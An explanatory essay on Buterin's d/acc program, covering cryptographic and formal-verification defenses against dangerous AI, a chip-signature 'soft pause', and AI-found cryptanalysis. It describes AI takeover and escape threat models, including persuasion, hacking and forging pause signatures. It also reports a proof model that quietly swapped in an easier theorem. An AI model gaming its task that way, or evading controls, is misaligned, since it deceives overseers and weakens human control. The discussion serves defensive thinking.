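# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc: cryptography and security as defenses against dangerous AI

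## What d/acc is and what it asks of cryptography and security

d/acc is a program for making the world safer from dangerous technologies, advanced AI above all, by speeding up the technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. Its author, Vitalik Buterin, co-founded Ethereum at 19; Fortune (2023) described it as the world's second most valuable blockchain. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner can rewrite it. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and Buterin lets the "d" stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

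Buterin introduced the name d/acc in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, a long essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. That same month, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, attributed the dispute to a split between effective altruists, many of whom fear that AI could kill everyone, and effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin's essay pleased people on both sides. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2024 for the podcast of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, guessed that nothing else had ever won approving reposts from both Andreessen and an account called "AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes".

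### A case for technology, with one exception

Much of the essay is a defense of progress. Buterin points to a chart of life expectancy over the last century, in which the overall rise is much larger than the dips from the world wars and China's Great Leap Forward. If technology does that much good, even a decade of delay leads to a great many avoidable deaths, and because industries depend on each other, slowing one may slow the rest. But he thinks people have to choose the direction of progress as well as its speed, because good outcomes don't happen automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after people spent decades worrying about the climate and paying for research.

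Buterin makes an exception for AI. He puts it in a different class from the printing press or the telephone because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake the human one, as humans once overtook other apes. The argument that it could cause extinction rests on what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off. Humans occupy the resources and could try to switch off a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. It would therefore have a reason to remove them whatever its ultimate goal. Nobody knows how to give such a system a goal of protecting people that would hold up in unexpected situations. Buterin calls all this speculative. In the 80,000 Hours interview he put the chance of a terrible outcome at 8 or 9%, down from about 10%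 a year earlier, partly because AI progress had felt slower to him that year. Progress since then has been too fast for that reason to still apply.

Buterin also worries that humanity could survive superintelligent AI but lose control to it. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old who could free them by signing a paper. He thinks that, with enough time to talk, they could persuade the child to sign, and that a superintelligence would escape human control just as easily, leaving people as something like pets.

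Buterin's remaining worry is that people will use AI to concentrate power. Rulers have limited attention, and have always needed officials to watch the provinces and soldiers willing to shoot, both of whom could refuse. AI removes the need for either. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and fears that similar tools could let a tiny elite run a country. In Russia, he notes, the police already let a protest happen, identify the participants afterwards with cameras and face recognition, and knock on their doors days or weeks later. He therefore distrusts even well-intentioned plans to save the world by "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". In nine social media polls, he asked whether people would rather see advanced AI monopolized by one body or delayed ten years for everyone, and a majority chose delay each time. The samples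 were small and drawn from people who read Buterin, so the results are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

### Mountains and steppes

The positive half of the program rests on the claim that the world is better when it favors defense, meaning that protecting something is easier than attacking it. Fewer people die in such a world, but Buterin cares as much about its effect on politics. When attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who tends to become their ruler. Easier defense lets small communities get by without such a protector.

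Buterin argues from geography. Mountains helped Switzerland, which gives much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, survive among much stronger neighbors. They also helped the peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, stay out of the reach of states. On the open Eurasian steppe, where nothing stops a cavalry army, people had to conquer or be conquered. Buterin wants technology to make the world easier to defend, as mountains do.

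This historical argument is weak. Buterin chose cases that fit it, and he grants that Swiss political skill also played a part. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a good protective tool often removes the need for a coercive rule. If vaccines arrive quickly, there is less reason to punish people for spreading a disease, and if the internet is secure, there are fewer hackers to pursue across borders. Buterin took the underlying idea from effective altruist writing, where it is called differential technology development, and he admits that many technologies are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Nuclear power, for example, favors neither side, though nuclear weapons favor offense.

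### Four areas of defense

*My techno-optimism* sorts the useful technologies into four areas. Two concern physical things, large and small.

Large-scale physical defense mostly means resilience, because Buterin is wary of weapons. People who build them for a cause they believe in cannot know who will use them next. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so he favors local solar power, local food production and satellite internet. Biological defense means air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection of new diseases in sewage, and vaccines that people can make locally and give themselves as a nasal spray. Part of the money from a 2021 donation by Buterin now pays for open-source work on airborne disease through a group called Balvi. He gave a large holding of a joke cryptocurrency to an Indian COVID relief fund, expecting it to raise perhaps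 $25 million, and the fund cashed out about $470 million.

The other two areas, information defense and cyber defense, both concern information. Buterin separates them by how easily reasonable people could agree on who the attacker is. Information defense covers scams, propaganda and disputed facts, where they often can't agree. His favorite example is Community Notes, the feature on X that shows corrections on posts when users who normally disagree with each other approve them. Cyber defense, which includes cryptography and formal verification, covers attacks such as computer break-ins, where people can readily agree on who the attacker is.

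Four tools matter for the rest of the story.

- **Public-key cryptography** uses a pair of keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the matching one secret. Whoever holds the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the published key can check the signature. This is how a browser knows that it has reached the real bank and not an impostor.
- **A hash function** scrambles data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter changes the whole fingerprint, and designers try to leave no structure that would help an attacker work backwards. Each block in a blockchain contains the fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks every later link.
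- **A zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
- **Formal verification** is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, the precise written statement of what the program must do. Ordinary testing tries some inputs; a proof covers every case that the specification describes.

Zero-knowledge proofs are the least intuitive of these, and Buterin explains them with an example from his own browsing. When he uses a VPN, a service that hides his location, websites keep asking him to prove he is human by clicking on pictures of fire hydrants. If his phone held a digital passport signed by a government, it could instead send only a proof that it holds a validly signed passport. The proof would show that the visitor is a real citizen without revealing which one. To stop one person from posing as many, the phone would also compute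 an identifier that is the same every time, for instance by hashing a secret tied to the passport together with the site's name.

This appeals to Buterin because none of it needs a trusted company in the middle. A signature check gives the same result whoever runs it. He can also cite cryptocurrency's track record. For over a decade, hundreds of billions of dollars have been held where any sufficiently good hacker could take them anonymously, and most of the money is still there. This is decent evidence that the defenses work, at least against human thieves.

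In the 2024 interview, Buterin imagined where software security might end up if everyone, including attackers, had a perfect bug finder. Every developer would run it before releasing anything, so attackers would find nothing left to exploit. He called this future very distant, but added that AI can go from no ability to superhuman ability within half a decade.

### How d/acc differs from its neighbors

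In January 2025 Buterin published a sequel, "d/acc: one year later", which the crypto news site ChainCatcher carried in translation as *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he explains d/acc by removing one of its parts at a time.

Without its emphasis on defense, d/acc would be close to effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose best-known advocate, "Beff Jezos", is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Buterin shares e/acc's impatience with slow drug approvals, but he disagrees with it, and with Andreessen's manifesto, that markets will find the right direction unaided. He also dislikes e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology, which seems to him to depend on the strongest power always being one of the good guys. Spreading offensive tools widely may prevent a dictatorship for a while, but it leaves everyone vulnerable until someone steps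 in to protect them.

The line may be hard to maintain in practice. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something within Ethereum, people change perhaps 10% of what they do and redescribe the other 90% as his vision. An AI company could easily do the same by relabeling most of its existing work as "defensive".

Without decentralization, d/acc would resemble plans for a single safe leader. Some people propose an international consortium with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Others hope for a "pivotal act", in which an AI does one thing that makes the world safe and then stops. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to win a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. Buterin objects that danger often starts at the center, and he cites the World Health Organization's long refusal to acknowledge that COVID spreads through the air.

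Buterin also doesn't trust competition among many AIs to keep people safe. If every AI grows at the same exponential rate, one that is twice as strong as its rival stays twice as strong. If stronger AIs grow faster, the lead widens, and a single breakthrough could end the competition. In the long run, he hopes people will build AI as a tool first and later connect it to human brains, so that they become part of the superintelligence.

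Without acceleration, d/acc would amount to a general halt in technological development. Buterin objects to the harm that delay would cause. He also thinks a halt would be unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead, and he fears that the enforcement powers needed to stop all cheating would be used for other purposes. He still allows for narrow limits, and considers nuclear non-proliferation a success so far.

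### Short timelines and legal liability

AI safety researchers replied to the first essay that better air filters and bug-free software are fine goals for the next fifty years, but that there may be only five. In the sequel, Buterin sums up their view as "it's looking likely we have three-year timelines until AGI" (quoted by BeInCrypto), meaning AI that matches humans across the board, with superintelligence another three years later. The critics therefore argue that "we can't just accelerate the good, we also have to slow down the bad", though The Blockchain (2025) quotes this line as Buterin's own view. His own range is far wider, with superintelligence arriving in five years or in fifty, but he concedes that his first essay offered no way to slow anything down beyond a vague appeal not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

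Buterin's current proposals are cautious. He thinks most AI rules are tailored too closely to current conditions. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own militaries from AI rules, and Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

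Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, seems more durable to Buterin because it isn't tied to a particular technology. He would start with users, which he says, as quoted by Bitcoinist, creates "a strong pressure to do AI in what I consider the right way", meaning as a tool that extends a person's thinking and keeps returning to that person for instructions. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to deployers, who offer AI as a service, and to developers, who build it. His most unusual proposal is to also hold people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give every hospital and power company a financial reason to secure its machines.

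The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found much of this backwards. Buterin described liability for developers as a kind of tax on control, under which those who keep control of what they build must use some of it for the public's purposes. In *AI #99*, Mowshowitz (2025) replies that such a tax rewards a company for releasing a dangerous model irreversibly, since the company then no longer controls it. Buterin's defense is that the strongest models will probably stay closed, but that holds only while open models lag behind. Mowshowitz also objects to holding the victim of a hack liable instead of whoever released the rogue AI, though he allows that this might push everyone to get insurance and improve their monitoring. His broader complaint, that liability applies only after the harm is done and extinction would leave nobody to sue, seems right.

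If liability weren't enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause" that cuts the world's industrial AI computing power for a year or two. He regards both measures as stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, so the defenses have to be in place by then.

### Three threats

Those defenses have to deal with three kinds of adversary, and the sequel names them together in passing: ordinary people, governments and superintelligent machines.

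Buterin relies mainly on biological, cyber and information defense against individuals who misuse AI. He prefers protection to punishment here. For example, nobody may ever learn who released an engineered virus, so the threat of prison does little to deter its release, but clean indoor air slows the virus regardless of who made it.

The emphasis shifts to privacy and independence when the threat is a state or company that uses AI to dominate. Encryption and zero-knowledge proofs limit what it can see. Blockchains let people hold money and keep records without relying on an institution that could cut them off, and locally produced energy and food make a blockade less effective. None of these tools stops street cameras from watching people, and *My techno-optimism* describes a possible compromise in which the physical world is watched more closely while the online world stays private.

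Buterin asks how an AI that turns on humanity would take over, and matches a defense to each route. It might hack our computers, which calls for cyber defense; create a super-plague, which calls for biological defense; or persuade us to trust it or to distrust one another, which calls for information defense. He doesn't list robot armies, which is odd given how much he fears militaries.

Cryptography and verified software are relevant to all three threats, but they would have to be much stronger to counter the third. Defenses against human attackers have to defeat people about as clever as the designers. Buterin lists formal verification and secure hardware among the things that could make society less vulnerable to cyberattack, including attack by a superintelligence, which would be much cleverer than anyone who designed the defense.

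## Cryptography as a limit on AI, and whether AI can break it

Cryptography is the d/acc defense whose strength depends least on how clever the attacker is. A skilled burglar can pick almost any lock, but forging a digital signature without the secret key would take more computation than all the world's computers could manage with known methods. Being clever helps an attacker only if they find a better method.

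An AI that took over most of the computers that run Ethereum could delay or block payments, but it couldn't spend the money in a wallet without that wallet's secret key, because a forged signature would fail anyone's check. It also couldn't read a file encrypted with a key it lacked, or produce a valid zero-knowledge proof of a false statement.

Cryptography doesn't help if the AI gets the key. Keys are stored on phones and laptops, and an AI that hacks the device can copy them. It might also persuade the owner to sign. The signature would be valid either way, since it proves only that someone used the key. Cryptography also does nothing against an engineered virus. It limits an AI only where people have made something depend on a signature. Buterin's boldest suggestion is to make the AI's own hardware depend on one.

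### The soft pause

The soft pause, Buterin's fallback if liability falls short, would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99%, as ChainCatcher (2025) reported. He thinks a year or two gained at a critical moment could be very valuable, because people get far more done in an emergency than when they are complacent. It would work like this:

1. Manufacturers add a small, tamper-resistant chip to every industrial AI processor. They leave consumer hardware alone.
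2. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each sign a short message that allows the processors to run for another week.
3. The chip checks the three signatures. If one is missing or invalid, the processor stops.

Any of the three bodies can start a pause by not signing. The signed message specifies a week but not a device, so signatures that work for one data center work for all of them. However, the three bodies could sign in secret and give the signatures only to a favored army. To prevent this, Buterin proposes an optional rule that the chip also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where everyone else could copy them.

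Buterin prefers this scheme to a legal order to shut down, which would probably exempt militaries, as other AI rules do. He also expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage extending the scheme to laptops. He thinks cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether people win a fight against a runaway AI.

The most obvious objection is that owners could tamper with the chip. They have physical access to the processor, and a government with a good laboratory might be able to disable the chip. Buterin would rely on random inspections, and his plan can tolerate some cheating because it doesn't aim to cover all computing power. But the cheaters would probably be the governments most determined to get ahead, so the last few percent of computing power could end up with the most dangerous users.

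Processors already sold are a bigger problem, because they have no such chip. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and the old processors stayed in use, they would still supply half of the total a year after the rule took effect. Their share would fall to 10%, the most that Buterin's plan allows, after 3.3 years, and to 1% after 6.6 years. Critics who expect human-level AI within three years would find this too slow, unless governments also tracked down the old processors.

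Any one of the three signers could stop most of the world's AI on its own, which is a lot of leverage for organizations that d/acc otherwise teaches people to distrust. The design prevents signers from favoring friends, and an AI trying to block a pause would need all three keys, but a single signer could still threaten to stop everything.

An AI could avoid the pause by finding a way to forge the signatures. Replacing the signature scheme in millions of processors would take a long time, so the pause would be reliable only if the mathematics behind the scheme were sound.

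### Why new mathematics matters more than speed

That mathematics depends on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that certain problems take impractically long to solve. In elliptic-curve cryptography, for example, the curve is a large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. The secret key is a number, *k*. To get the published key, the owner adds a fixed starting point to itself *k* times. Shortcuts make this quick even when *k* has 77 digits, but nobody has published a quick way to work backwards from the result to *k*.

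The best generic attack moves among the points more or less at random until it reaches the same point by two different routes. This gives an equation from which the attacker can calculate *k*. The number of steps is roughly the square root of the number of points, so a 256-bit curve, which has about 2^256 points, requires about 2^128 steps, or 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that did 10^18 steps a second would need about 10^13 years, hundreds of times the age of the universe.

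If the machine were a million times faster, it would still need ten million years. But if someone found a method that took 2^64 steps, the original machine would finish in 18 seconds. An attacker would therefore gain far more from a better method than from a faster machine. In 1997 the cryptographer Victor Shoup proved that no method using only the addition rule can do much better than the square root, so a much faster attack has to exploit something special about the curve. An AI that is very good at mathematics might find such an attack.

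AI has also proved that some problems are hard, but not in the way cryptography requires. The 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a certain quantity, the permanent, for every large table of numbers, but it does not establish any cryptographic assumption. Cryptography needs problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen key and against every kind of algorithm. Even a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in complexity theory, wouldn't show that such problems exist.

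The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was widely believed, held that a basic type of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. OpenAI has refuted it, and researchers have already used the result to attack some lattice problems slightly faster on ordinary computers, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers.

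### Curves, lattices and hashes

Some assumptions are much more exposed than others. The most exposed are those behind elliptic curves and RSA, an older public-key scheme that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, would break both with a method the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to do this.

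Lattice-based cryptography was meant to replace them. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and breaking the cryptography requires something like finding the grid point nearest to a given spot. The US standards agency, NIST, has two main lattice standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures. To save space and time, both use structured lattices, whose points follow an extra algebraic pattern. A mathematician might find a way to exploit that pattern, so these lattices carry more risk than generic ones.

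Hash functions are the safest of the three because they are built to have no such pattern. The best general quantum attack on a 256-bit hash still takes about 2^128 steps. Hash functions are also enough on their own to make signatures. In the simplest scheme, the signer picks 256 pairs of random secret numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a message, the signer hashes it into 256 bits and reveals one number from each pair, the left one if the bit is 0 and the right one if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare them with the published list. A forger would have to work backwards from a published hash to a number that produces it. But the signature is 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature, and each key can sign only one message. Newer versions have smaller signatures and tie many keys together.

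If only hash functions survived, we would be close to a world that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo called Minicrypt. It is one of five imaginary worlds he described in 1995, each with different answers to the big questions about computational hardness. Minicrypt has functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but no public-key encryption. It still has digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs, and encryption between people who already share a secret key.

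Two strangers would have trouble communicating privately, because nobody knows how to build secure public-key encryption from hash functions alone. Ralph Merkle found a partial solution in the 1970s that makes an eavesdropper do roughly the square of the work the strangers do. If they do 2^30 steps, the eavesdropper needs 2^60, which the machine in the example above would do in about a second.

A hash-only Ethereum could therefore keep its wallets, records and proofs, and the soft pause would still work. Private communication would be harder, because people would have to meet to exchange keys or rely on a company that shares a key with each of them. That company could read everything they send, and Buterin wants cryptography to remove that kind of middleman.

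Ethereum's wallets still use elliptic curves, but its developers have been moving toward hashes. In July 2025 Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, set out a ten-year vision called "lean Ethereum" on the foundation's *Research & Development* blog. He presented it as a personal view, and its main ingredients included hash-based signatures and compact proofs. In October 2026 Buterin, replying to a warning from Drake, said that lattices might take serious hits, and the next hit came within weeks.

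### What AI found in 2026

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK's designers then withdrew it, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026). The same research produced a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key. The shortened version repeats the cipher's scrambling step seven times, while the full version repeats it at least ten times. Neither result affected any system in use, but HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review before the attack was found.

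On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal version of its model Claude. The main result is a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices. Its running time grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*), where *n* measures the size of the structured pieces. Cryptographers had believed that the time needed to solve these problems grew much more quickly, at an exponential rate.

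This does not break the new standards, because a growth rate reveals little about how many steps an attack takes at a given size. NIST's two standards use *n* = 256, which gives 2^64 steps if you ignore the formula's constants. That would be a disaster, but the constants are enormous. CIRG, whose members had received the papers two weeks early and used AI to optimize the attack, found that it needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards. The older attacks need far fewer operations, and they are already hopeless. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports an estimate by Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, that the new algorithms need at least billions of reliable qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Today's machines have thousands of much less reliable ones.

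The papers weakened one argument for the standards. The best practical attacks ignore the algebraic pattern, as Keegan Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, so cryptographers had treated structured lattices as about as hard to break as generic ones. The new attack shows that this is false for very large lattices. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will reach the sizes that people use. Anthropic found no faster attack on generic lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them.

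CIRG advised continuing to replace the old schemes, since a quantum computer could break those with far less effort. It also recommended hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Major browsers already use a hybrid that pairs an elliptic curve with ML-KEM.

### The weaknesses nobody will describe

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies issued a more serious warning on a separate matter. They announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. UK officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register quoted in Michael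 Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) explained that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Many people had wrongly assumed that all this was about the lattice papers. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither company will publish its methods, but both now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

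Elliptic curves of the size in the worked example are the most likely to be affected. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to look for every elliptic curve except two larger ones. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers from this that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method wouldn't be urgent without much better quantum hardware. The security company Bitsight reads the same list as a plain inventory. Christopher Soghoian writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of the most common curves, was broken.

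Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack beats the expected effort, even an impractical one. Cutting the work on a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to 2^100 would break it in this sense, but the machine in the example would still need 40,000 years. Nobody outside a small circle knows where between 2^64 and 2^128 the new attack falls, or whether it concerns these curves at all. Valsorda's inference is still reasonable, and Google has acted in line with it. From March 2027, its Chrome browser will stop trusting any authority that uses P-256 keys to vouch for websites.

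This matters for Buterin's own field because Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets use another 256-bit curve, which the NSA's list would also cover, though no official statement names it. Within hours of the warning, four bitcoin wallets untouched since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, safer kinds of address.

The secrecy is also awkward for d/acc. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography, and that for any work that continues, the agency wants security clearances and a first look at the findings. Buterin called in December for researchers to publish such findings openly, and CIRG wants AI companies to reveal even which systems resisted attack. Openness would let everyone judge which schemes to trust, but publishing a working attack on elliptic curves while most wallets still depend on them would be dangerous, so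 some delay seems justified. If the delay had no end date, only a few companies and the NSA would know which of the schemes everyone else relies on are flawed.

### Smaller margins

Buterin still doesn't expect AI to break existing algorithms completely. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems*, he expects it to shrink their security margins, because it can consider more variables and structures at once than a human researcher and so find constructions that people would miss. But very complicated algorithms carry a lot of overhead, which can cancel their advantage in practice. Developers could respond by using longer keys, though this would reduce speed somewhat. He foresees one big disruption followed by tougher baseline protections, rather than an endless series of failures.

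The lattice attack fits this well so far, since its overhead is so large that it is useless. HAWK fits less well, since its designers withdrew it instead of lengthening its keys, but it was new and nobody relied on it. Longer keys may also add less security than they used to. When the computation needed for an attack grows exponentially with *n*, doubling *n* squares it. When it grows like *n*^(log *n*), squaring it from *n* = 256 requires making *n* about ten times larger. NIST's two standards avoid this particular problem because their stronger versions keep *n* at 256 and add more pieces.

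Even if Buterin is right that the disruption will happen only once, it could do serious damage. Replacing the broken cryptography in a hurry makes mistakes in the new software more likely. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have a method. Signatures avoid this problem if people switch to a new scheme before anyone learns to forge the old one. But every wallet owner has to switch in time, and some have died or lost their keys. If Ethereum or Bitcoin keeps accepting the old signatures, whoever first learns to forge them can take those owners' coins.

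## Formal verification and secure software against AI attackers

An attacker who can steal a secret key through a software bug does not need to break the cryptography. Many security professionals think such bugs will always exist and that developers can only patch them as they turn up.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that the "endgame" of cybersecurity is "very defense-favoring". He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one branch of the scenario, a superintelligence kills humanity by 2030.

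### Why defenders might win in the end

The argument builds on the perfect bug finder that Buterin imagined in 2024, which developers would run on a program before attackers saw it. The argument holds only if developers also have the tool, since attackers who had it to themselves would find plenty of bugs. In 2024 Buterin thought such a tool was a long way off, but a year later he argued that progress as fast as *AI 2027* assumes could produce it.

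Buterin expects bugs to survive because it can be hard to work out what people want a program to do, and because companies will keep choosing new features over safer code where security matters less. He thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He seems right about companies' priorities but wrong about the difficulty of working out what people want. For example, a hospital's rules on who may change a patient's dose in an emergency are complicated, and a mistake in them could kill someone.

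Buterin's evidence for the endgame is thin. It is a trendline of bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey he commissioned from OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. The trendline assumes developers use the best security techniques, but attackers look for code whose developers didn't. It also shows the rate of bugs, while attackers care about the total number. If the rate falls to a tenth while programs grow ten times longer, attackers have as many bugs to find as before. Buterin acknowledges that his view is "more optimistic than is currently mainstream thought" among very smart people in the field.

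*AI 2027* imagines a hundred million superintelligent AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin also argues, independently of the trend, that if these copies can't write code free of such flaws, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario supposes. This is a fair reply, provided that some of the copies work for the defenders.

Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* gives a clearer reason to expect the same endgame. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found. When both sides find very few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. Once both sides can find nearly all of them, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds.

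Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and the two sides search independently and equally well. If each finds a share *p*, the attacker is left with 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 |

In this example, better bug finders first make things 25 times worse, and defenders don't get back to where they started until both sides find 99% of the flaws. Chauvin likewise expects "a bumpy transition in 2026 and 2027" before AI favors defense. The calculation is crude because two sides using the same AI would find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender, and because a flaw the developer has fixed still works against everyone who hasn't installed the fix. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's site, expects defenders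 to benefit in new software but finds the outlook less simple for existing programs because of slow patching and old code.

Relying on bug finders alone might also favor whoever is richest. Buterin quotes a pessimist who thinks that protecting a system now means spending more on AI than its attackers do. A mathematical proof could remove that advantage for whatever it covers, because no amount of computing power will find an exception to a true theorem.

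### From specification to proof

Buterin (2026) explains how such proofs work in "A shallow dive into formal verification", a May essay that ChainCatcher published in translation as *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?* His first example is the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number is the sum of the previous two. Every third number is even and the rest are odd. To prove that this always holds, he starts with the first three, which are odd, odd and even. Any such group is followed by another, because odd + even is odd, even + odd is odd, and odd + odd is even.

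A computer can check a proof written in a language designed for proofs, such as Lean. Lean's checker compares each step with fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Programs are mathematical objects, so a statement like "this program never reveals the key" can be a theorem. People write the specification, someone finds a proof that the code meets it, and the checker verifies the proof.

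Finding proofs used to be so tedious that formal verification stayed a niche method for almost 60 years. AI is well suited to the job because, as the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the proof checker catches any nonsense the AI produces. Buterin lets a model work on a proof for hours without supervision. One of the models he uses, Leanstral, is small enough to run on his laptop, so a developer needn't depend on a large AI company. But Leanstral once replaced the theorem it was supposed to prove with an easier one, so he still has to read the final theorem statement.

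AI-written proofs could also make software faster. Decades ago, programmers stopped writing most code directly in processor instructions because it was too hard to read, and code that people can't read is hard to secure. Buterin suggests having two versions of a program, a simple one for people to read and a fast one for computers to run, with a proof that both always give the same result.

*evm.asm*, an early experiment started by the Ethereum developer Yoichi Hirai, applies this to the EVM, the part of Ethereum that executes transactions. In *evm.asm*, adding two 256-bit numbers takes 30 instructions, because the processor handles only 64 bits at a time and has to carry digits between the pieces. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, Hirai describes approving 200 to 600 AI-written changes a day from a phone. Nobody could review that much code carefully, so its safety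 depends on the checker and on whether the theorems are the right ones.

### A transfer that creates money

It is easy to choose the wrong theorem, or too few. Suppose a payment program moves money like this:

1. Read the balances of the sender and the receiver.
2. Stop if the sender doesn't have enough.
3. Set the sender's balance to the number read for the sender, minus the amount.
4. Set the receiver's balance to the number read for the receiver, plus the amount.

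If Alice has 10 coins, Bob has 5, and she sends him 3, they end up with 7 and 8, and the total is still 15. A developer could test thousands of pairs of accounts and see nothing wrong.

But if Alice sends 3 coins to herself, the program reads her balance of 10 twice. It sets the balance to 7, then overwrites that with 13. Sending herself her whole balance doubles it, so ten such transfers turn her 10 coins into 10,240.

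The developer could catch this by trying to prove that a transfer never changes the total, for any accounts and any amount. When the accounts are different, one balance falls by the same amount that the other rises, so the total stays the same. When they are the same account, step 4 erases the effect of step 3 and the total rises. The proof fails in this case, so the developer can see what to fix. If the program reads the receiver's balance after step 3 instead of before it, Alice goes from 10 to 7 and back to 10, and the theorem is true.

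The corrected program could still let a thief move Alice's coins to his own account, because that doesn't change the total either. The developer therefore needs a second theorem, that a balance falls only when its owner has signed an order. The thief could still resubmit one of Alice's old signed orders, so the developer also needs a third theorem, that each order works only once. Formal verification provides no way to know whether the developer has listed every theorem the program needs.

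AI can already do this kind of work on real programs. In *evm-smith*, an AI wrote an 86-byte Ethereum contract and a Lean proof that the contract stays solvent even if other programs call it again before it finishes. People then have to audit only the theorems, which are much shorter than the code and proofs together, but an omission like the missing rule about signatures would be in those theorems.

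### What the proofs leave out

Buterin concedes most of this. A proof shows only that code matches a specification, and he doesn't think anyone can write down everything people intend. Ten versions of the EVM could therefore be provably identical and still share a fatal flaw.

He also lists failures in formally verified software. CompCert's developers proved that this compiler faithfully translates code into processor instructions. In 2011 researchers found that it could produce an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a 16-bit space, which can't hold anything below −32,768. The developers' mathematical description of the processor had left out this limit. In 2022 another paper reported that a version of CompCert printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. Ordinary testing with randomly generated programs had exposed the mistake.

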